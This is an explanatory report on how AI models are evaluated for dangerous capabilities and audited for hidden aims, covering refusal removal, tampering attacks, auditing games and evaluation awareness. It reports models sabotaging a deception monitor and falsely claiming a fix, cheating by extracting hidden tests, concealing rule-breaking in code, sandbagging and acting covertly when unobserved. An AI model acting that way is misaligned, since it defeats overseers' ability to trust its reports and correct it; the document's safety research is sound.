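A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with grave harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, if someone removed or bypassed its safeguards.

Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities want to know the most that a model could do for a skilled and determined user. A refusal is a good result in a test of safeguards, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did on a set of written questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it beat the experts. Treating the zero as a measure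 of the model's knowledge would have produced a **false negative**, a result that misses a capability that was there.

Weak elicitation causes the same error. A model may fail a hacking task because the instructions were unclear, it had no tool for running code, or it ran out of tokens. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that ten governments' testing bodies produced through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators who neglect elicitation can badly misjudge what a model can do.

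Evaluators can also overestimate a model's capabilities. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly on average, whichever prompt it gets. An evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions and reports the best score. If the scores vary independently by chance, the best will typically be about 53%. The guide therefore advises evaluators to choose their prompts using one set of questions, usually 70–80% of the total, and to take the final score from the rest.

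### What each form of access adds

A model can still refuse requests after its filters are switched off, so testers can use a helpful-only version to avoid those refusals. OpenAI invited biologists to try their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and to judge how much the models would help novices and experts.

An evaluator without access to a helpful-only model may leave refused questions out of the score, but the resulting score can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right. It scores 7% if refusals count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anything from 7% to 97%. The model probably refused the most dangerous questions, so the 10 it answered are a poor sample of the full set.

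The raw chain of thought can show whether a model failed because it lacked the knowledge, misread the question or decided not to help. OpenAI gave several outside groups the raw chain of thought partly so they could look for **sandbagging**, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

Token probabilities help evaluators detect rare successes. If a model gives the right answer 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The probabilities would show the 2% directly. A 2% success rate matters because an attacker who can recognise a right answer would need only about 50 attempts on average to get one. Probabilities help less when the model reasons at length first, because the chance of each answer then depends on which reasoning it wrote.

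Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting has not. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for testing models that users will be able to fine-tune. An evaluator with full access to the internals can go further by choosing what the training rewards or altering activations while the model runs.

### Changing the model as well as the question

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much evaluators miss if they can change only the input. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight methods of **unlearning**, which is training meant to make a model lose a particular kind of knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved each method's model at eight stages of training and added one existing model, for a total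 of 65.

They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with five attacks that changed the input and six that tampered with the weights or activations. The table gives some of the models' scores on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would earn about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| After representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
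| After erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| After random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| After tamper-resistant training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only send inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting worked, because the best input attack left the model scoring barely above chance. Tampering brought the score back almost to where it started. The same tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so it probably didn't simply teach the model biology, and most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Tamper-resistant training held up better, but the resulting model had trouble writing fluent text.

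On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. AISI also ran an input attack that it kept secret from most of the research team, to stand in for attacks nobody has thought of yet. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. Fine-tuning also tended to do better than input attacks in a smaller experiment on nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests.

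Any finite set of attacks gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a better attack may exist. Someone who can change the model has more ways to raise that bound than someone who can only change the input, but the result is still an estimate. On the original Llama model, the best input attack did better than any tampering attack. Che and colleagues tested only versions of that one small model.

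Testing a hosted model with fine-tuning attacks may overstate what customers could achieve. When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, overstating this is usually safer than understating it, though it could keep a useful product off the market.

### Training a model to do its worst

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which outside experts reviewed, applied this idea on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had good data and millions of dollars for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

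For biology, OpenAI researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser and material from experts. They also had o3, a stronger OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

The biology training raised the model's scores substantially, but the trained model still beat o3 on only one of four internal tests, by one point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On outside tests, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a competing open-weight model.

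The hacking training made little difference. Without hints, the model could not complete any of the exercises on simulated computer networks. It often managed its time badly, used its tools wrongly or gave up too early, and more training on hacking puzzles did not fix these general weaknesses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal panel reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area.

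Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more from gpt-oss. They also compared it with rival models that they had not fine-tuned in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it probably was.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also hide a gradual rise in danger. OpenAI gave considerable weight to how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. If ten developers in turn each released a model that scored three points higher than the last, the total gain would be thirty points, though each developer could truthfully say it had added little. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering the absolute level of danger too.

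Thinking Machines cites OpenAI's study as a template for its own tests of Inkling and Inkling-Small, open-weight models it released in 2026. The company trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release, and one of them, FAR.AI, tested them in these areas. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes removing refusals but not the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI carried out, and it gives no scores, so it provides weaker evidence about the worst case than OpenAI's study does.

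Evaluators with less money can run the cheaper attacks. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many of them in one toolkit. It measures both whether a model complies after an attack and whether it is still useful, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason poses little threat.

### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026. OpenAI switched off the API's filters on biological content, but the models kept their trained refusals.

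This hardly mattered on written questions. SecureBio gave the later version four knowledge tests, and it refused at most 4.9% of the questions on any of them. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. It scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only some of the questions.

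The results were less clear when the model had to carry out a task. SecureBio gave it nine tasks in protein design, which can be used for medicine or for harm, and the model often refused. SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few attempts without a refusal. Excluding the refusals also discarded evidence, because the model sometimes said it would not help and then did much of the work anyway. On the planning task, it said this every time but still earned points.

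Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two versions. In one exchange, the model proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished study. It generally withheld practical detail on high-risk questions, but sometimes gave more when given a harmless-sounding reason for asking. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks.

These results are good evidence that GPT-5.5 knew a great deal of virology, but much weaker evidence of how much it could help someone who got past its refusals, which testers need to know to set an upper bound. SecureBio could have tested this directly with a helpful-only version.

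### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, got more access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's guide to setting the model up for long tasks. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire.

METR's main measure is the **time horizon**. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon fell to 27 minutes at a success rate of 80%.

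GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. Its estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
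|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. By comparison, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

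None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is enough to establish an upper bound on the model's ability. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes may overstate it. Leaving them out removes some of the longest tasks, which were the most informative about a model this capable. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement.

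More access to the model alone would not have solved this. METR already had the chain of thought and a version without guardrails, but it also needed long tasks on which cheating was impossible or at least easy to discourage. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, the developer whose claims the evaluation was meant to check.

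As conditions of access, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. But it disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

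This can happen under contract terms that OpenAI has published, which treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require testers to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, but METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment doesn't remove the legal restriction. Evaluators can avoid the restriction by testing a model after its release without the developer's involvement, as METR has done with DeepSeek's models, but then their results come too late to affect the release.

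### Laboratories and secrets

Even testing a perfect copy of a model with no refusals would leave some questions unanswered. In biology, much of the difficulty lies in practical skills that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. To approximate a test of these skills, OpenAI asked PhD scientists to describe procedures they had used that nobody could find online, then to write questions about what happens when a step goes wrong. Because the answers are still text, they don't show whether the model would help a novice do the work. To learn that, researchers have to compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet. For laboratory skills, this requires a suitable laboratory, volunteers and harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms.

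Secrecy is the main obstacle to testing models for nuclear weapons capabilities, because governments classify much of what they know about weapon design. Evaluators without a security clearance, including most employees of AI companies, can't write good questions about it or tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake. Government weapons specialists can mark the answers, though they may have to keep the results secret.

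A model can practise on simulated networks to develop cyber skills, but Wallace and colleagues say the networks they used were simpler than those of real companies. Intelligence agencies know more about how attackers break into defended systems. In June 2026, a US executive order required agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and use them in setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point.

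Keeping such tests secret stops developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning from them, but it also stops outsiders from judging the tests. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that when the White House finished the details of its voluntary tests in August, an official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since refused to give a nonprofit key documents about the programme, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. METR's readers could see that its three estimates disagreed, but the public might never know if a classified test had the same problem.

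Government institutes also improve the methods that other evaluators use. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published advice on cheating in tests of AI agents. It has also worked with AISI on analysing test records, which evaluators use to detect when a model has cheated or quietly refused. The international guide refers evaluators to both.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies submit them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Anthropic reportedly declined to submit a new model in September, the second time in a month, according to Kelly. AISI also warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their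 models. A test just before release would come too late for these risks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months. A larger token limit might produce higher scores, so these results are not an upper bound on what the models can do.

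### What a deployer could never do

A hospital or an employer that uses a hosted model can't switch off the developer's filters, obtain a helpful-only version or train the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. It usually gets the model only after release, too late for testing to inform the developer's decision to release it. It also has no access to classified knowledge and usually has nobody qualified to judge whether an answer about a virus is dangerous.

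The developer has to remove a model's refusals and fine-tune it to test for dangerous capabilities before release, with outside evaluators and government specialists to check the work and supply knowledge that the developer lacks. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model could run the same tests, but by then the weights are public. It would also be a bad idea for thousands of businesses to each build the most dangerous version of a model they can, since any of them might lose control of it.

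As with safeguards, the deployer still has to test whatever it connects the model to. A biotechnology company that lets a model run its laboratory robots may create an ability that the developer never tested, so someone with the right expertise should test the model and robots together before staff use them.

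## Testing for hidden aims and for behaviour that changes under test

A model may do harm that nobody asked for. In an experiment at Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sabotage the company's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). When asked to fix repeated crashes in a program that monitors other AI systems for signs of deception, the model emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the fault.

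A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it to the people it works for. Ordinary testing can easily miss one because the model may do nearly all its work well, or behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

### Auditing games

Researchers use **auditing games** to measure how good auditors are at finding hidden aims. One group trains a known flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Researchers can't use commercial models for this because nobody knows which of them have hidden aims. If several groups of auditors have different access, the game also gives some idea of how much each kind of access helps.

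Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The training data included invented documents about an imaginary Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt someone, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal this.

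VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reported in March 2025 that four teams looked for the hidden aim. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found it, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

This result is weaker evidence for giving auditors the weights than it seems, because the three successful teams also had the training data. Their success doesn't show which of the two they needed, and only one team tried without either.

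Later experiments used AI agents as auditors, because an agent can replay the game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent talk to the model, search the training data and use some interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to winning.

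The main interpretability tool was a **sparse autoencoder**, which splits an activation into many components that each tend to match a recognisable concept. Researchers have to train it on text. The agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

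Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a newer agent. When it could search only the early training data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. It did worse when it could search all the training data, because it spent its time on the later stages, where it expected the problem to be. The researchers conclude that earlier successes "crucially relied on training data access".

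A natural language autoencoder consists of one model that turns an activation into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Agents with this tool found the root cause of the tested model's behaviour without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

Access to the weights was enough in this case, but only with the right tool applied to the right layer. Descriptions from a version trained on activations from just before the middle of the network often mentioned reward-model bias. A version trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network identified individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not what connected them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. The descriptions also contain many false details,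 so auditors look for themes that recur from one token to the next.

### Where queries did better

Queries did better in a larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or being sceptical of any specific law to regulate AI. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

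An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then submitted ten guesses. It won if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Share of runs won |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
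| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, the techniques in the last three rows did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agents rarely used them well. The agent never tried plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easier models. When the researchers instilled the behaviour with documents and used the weaker method to prevent confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder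 picked out features about programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The results of AuditBench and the Anthropic game conflict less than they seem to, because the auditors had different goals. In AuditBench, the auditor only had to name a behaviour, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in any conversation. In the Anthropic game, the auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same difference within a single game. Their tool helped agents find the root cause but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. Queries seem good at revealing what a model does, and deeper access is more useful for finding out why.

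AuditBench also tests its auditors leniently. They get ten guesses, and because all 56 models have a planted flaw, the experiment can't show how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model.

### Three kinds of secret

Whether a tool works can depend on what the model is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. A small AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. The table shows the results when the auditor asked about the secret directly.

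| Secret | Choosing the first words of a reply | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Right more than 90% of the time | Some help |
| A coded instruction in the prompt | Success above 90% | Some help |
| A particular word, such as "gold" | Little help | Little help |

A guess at the user's gender would be right half the time, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. An auditor starts the model's reply with "My secret is", and the model continues with the most likely next words, which are often the truth. This failed for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed the word in English, but asking for it in another language worked better.

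Reading activations worked less well because a model can refuse a question about its secret without using the secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. The same tools did better on ordinary requests that required the model to use the secret. This probably applies to real audits too, so an auditor with the weights should examine activations during ordinary tasks as well as during direct questioning.

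Cywiński and colleagues class all their prompting methods as black-box, but some need more access than an ordinary customer has. To make a model write the user's next message, an auditor has to control the hidden markers that separate speakers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but for a hosted model the developer would have to allow it.

Even with generous query access, auditors can miss hidden loyalties and backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that query-only audits missed a model's narrow loyalty to one person when the auditors did not know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected with any feasible number of queries.

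### Hiding an ability

Sandbagging is a hidden aim that would undermine the dangerous-capability evaluations on which many release decisions depend. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

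The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

Queries failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, and a good imitation is hard to distinguish from real weakness by reading the output. Probes did better. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them.

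In a further 80 person-hours, the auditors could also fine-tune the models, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so it worked poorly as a detector. This may not matter much for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the evaluator can use the higher score without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

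This method works with grey-box access through a fine-tuning interface, but it needs a correct answer to the kind of question being tested, because training on other tests didn't work. For a question about a dangerous virus, someone has to know the answer and be allowed to use it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons.

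### A saboteur that did not hide

Queries can be enough when a model makes little effort to hide what it is doing. The model that disabled the deception monitor was one of three saboteurs in a game that also included two normal models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

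Without him, the agent would have caught only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues note that all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

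In one conversation, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model without permission. It refused, as a well-behaved model should, but in its chain of thought it had considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it the trust and freedom to do real sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the reply would have marked it as a pass.

### When a model recognises a test

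Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. In 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, it disclosed that it thought it was being tested. Evaluators therefore can't rely on models to mention that they recognise a test. The gap doesn't necessarily mean concealment, since a model might recognise a test without this affecting anything it writes.

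To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the awareness and leave the test the same. Apollo Research did this with OpenAI's o3, in a project it ran jointly with OpenAI. The researchers edited o3's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information relevant to its task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

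| Edit to the reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove remarks about being in a test | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert such remarks | 24.5% | 18.6% |

In both experiments, o3 acted covertly about 24% of the time without the remarks and clearly less often with them. An evaluator who counted only the conversations in which o3 had identified the test would have seen little more than half the rate of covert action found without the remarks.

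This experiment requires the raw chain of thought and a way to edit it before the model continues. Ordinary API customers have neither, though a developer could provide both without releasing the weights. Editing the text can't remove awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in it, so the true effect of awareness on o3 may have been larger than measured.

### Awareness that never reaches the page

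Detecting a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested requires access to its activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, describes looking for this awareness in automated audits, in which another AI plays out risky scenarios with the model. Anthropic first removed scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring, then used a tool to describe in words the model's activations just before it replied.

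| Sign of awareness in the model's turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The system card gives 7.6% for the last three rows combined, and Apollo Research quotes 6.5% and 0.8% from the same analysis, which leaves 0.3% for the row that covers both. Someone reading only the model's text would therefore have noticed about one in seven of the turns that showed awareness.

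As a check, Anthropic applied the tool to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff and found signs of awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. This suggests the tool isn't flagging awareness indiscriminately. But coding work has lower stakes than scenarios about shutdown or nuclear material, and Anthropic accepts that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes conversations. Results from a separate probe agreed only weakly with the tool's. The 6.5% figure is better evidence that unspoken awareness exists than of how common it is.

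Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned this. Rewriting the questions to sound more natural tended to reduce the signs. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who wanted help interpreting a lab result. Any tester can rewrite questions this way, but only someone who can read the model's activations can check whether it still recognised a test.

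Activations can also suggest what a model is trying to do when its actions are ambiguous. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small automated scripts. It used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions of the activations at that line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". A careful reader of the code could have found the false statement, but not this evidence of its purpose. Anthropic didn't test whether the activations caused the behaviour.

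### Switching the awareness off

One way to test for a causal effect is to suppress the awareness inside the model. Anthropic compared activations on prompts in which an AI agent recognises a test with activations on similar prompts in which it doesn't. The average difference gives a direction, d, which Anthropic scaled to the length of a typical activation in the middle of the network. While the model went through the audits, each activation v became

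v′ = v − 0.1 × d

Karvonen and Marks corrected for bias by moving activations to a fixed midpoint, whereas this edit pushes them all in the same direction. A much stronger push would have made the model's output incoherent.

Misbehaviour increased moderately. The largest effect was that the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Pushing the activations in random directions had less effect or none, so the change wasn't just the result of disturbing the model. With its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview still misbehaved less often than two unedited earlier Claude models.

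The model's ordinary test results therefore made it look somewhat safer than it was, but the experiment didn't reveal a model hiding its aims until testing ended. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so the final version may differ. Suppressing one direction may also leave other traces of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. Auditors would train probes on the activations that drive a model's decisions, to tell tests from real use. If the probes did better than chance, the auditors would count this as a warning however well the model behaved. This would catch a model that had never misbehaved in a test. But nearly any capable model might fail, just as it would probably carry some trace of a user's politics. The suppression experiment is more informative because it measures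 a change in behaviour.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Nearly all the success rates in this field come from tests on flaws that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can leave clear traces in its activations. In an early draft by Cywiński and colleagues, tools that read activations worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. The tools' advantage shrank after the researchers mixed at least ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training.

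Planted flaws could also be unusually hard to find. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and a model that picked up a bad aim by accident would lack that training. The sandbaggers learned to underperform directly, so they didn't need to plan it in their chain of thought, where a monitor might have read it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A success rate of 58% on AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but it isn't the chance of catching a hidden aim in a commercial model.

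Some evidence comes from faults that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led Anthropic to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An outside evaluator with the weights might have formed the same suspicion, but would have needed the training data to confirm it. Unlike a hidden aim, the fault was also plain to see in the model's answers.

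### Who could make these checks

Normally only the developer has everything these methods need, including the computing power. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized open-weight model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, after a separate preparatory stage. The trained tool generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so auditors can't run it over an entire long conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models, so anyone studying those models needs much less computing power.

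The developer also has the most to lose from a bad result and may be slow to suspect its own model. External evaluators can be more suspicious, but they depend on the developer for access to hosted models, so Apollo Research wants them to have whatever the developer's own testers use. Many of the studies described here come wholly or partly from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the ones on Claude's activations.

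An employer with only black-box access to a hiring model can do almost none of this testing. It could ask the model whether it has a hidden aim, but models with planted aims have usually been trained to deny it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could try the simpler methods, such as having the model write the user's messages, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

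A deployer does have a record of the model's work on real tasks, which contain fewer signs of a test. If the hospital's model behaved differently with real patients than it had in the developer's evaluations, the difference would appear first in the hospital's logs. The hospital would have to notice it among thousands of ordinary notes and then send the example to someone who could inspect the model's internals.

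## What only the training data can show

Querying a model or inspecting its weights is a poor way to settle some questions about how its developer made it. These include whether the training data contained the questions later used to test the model, whether it contained personal or copyrighted material, whether the developer removed hazardous text, and whether someone added poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. The training data is usually the main source of evidence on these four questions. It also helps auditors trace bias and find hidden aims, but for those tasks it is one of several sources.

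**Contamination**, the presence of test questions in the training data, can make a weak model look strong. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and its training data included 60 of the 200 questions on a public test of such problems, along with their answers. If it repeats those 60 answers and solves 60% of the other 140 questions, it scores 72%, and a buyer who saw only the score would overrate it.

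### Guessing from the model's behaviour

**Membership inference** means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text or record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal that the person had been a patient.

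The usual methods for testing whether a language model was trained on a particular text need token probabilities, so they require grey-box access. Training raises the probabilities a model gives to its training text, so the tester treats a high average as a sign that the text was included. Common text gets high probabilities too, so some methods compare the result with a second model's, or with how much ordinary compression software can shrink the text.

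Researchers score each of these methods by the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and a public training dataset, so they could check the results. Except on computer code, no method scored above 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. One likely reason is that developers train large models on enormous datasets, usually in about one pass, so each text leaves little trace. Texts outside the training data also overlap with texts in it. In Wikipedia articles that were not in the data, about a third of all seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in it.

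Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many had used old articles as the training texts and new ones as the outside texts. A method could do well on such a test just by telling old from new. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards as the outside texts, the best score on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a word-counting program that, without querying a model, identified 94.7% of the training texts on one popular benchmark, with false alarms on 5% of the others.

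Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data before training, so the texts a model had already processed differed only by chance from those still to come. None of six published methods did significantly better than guessing at telling the two groups apart.

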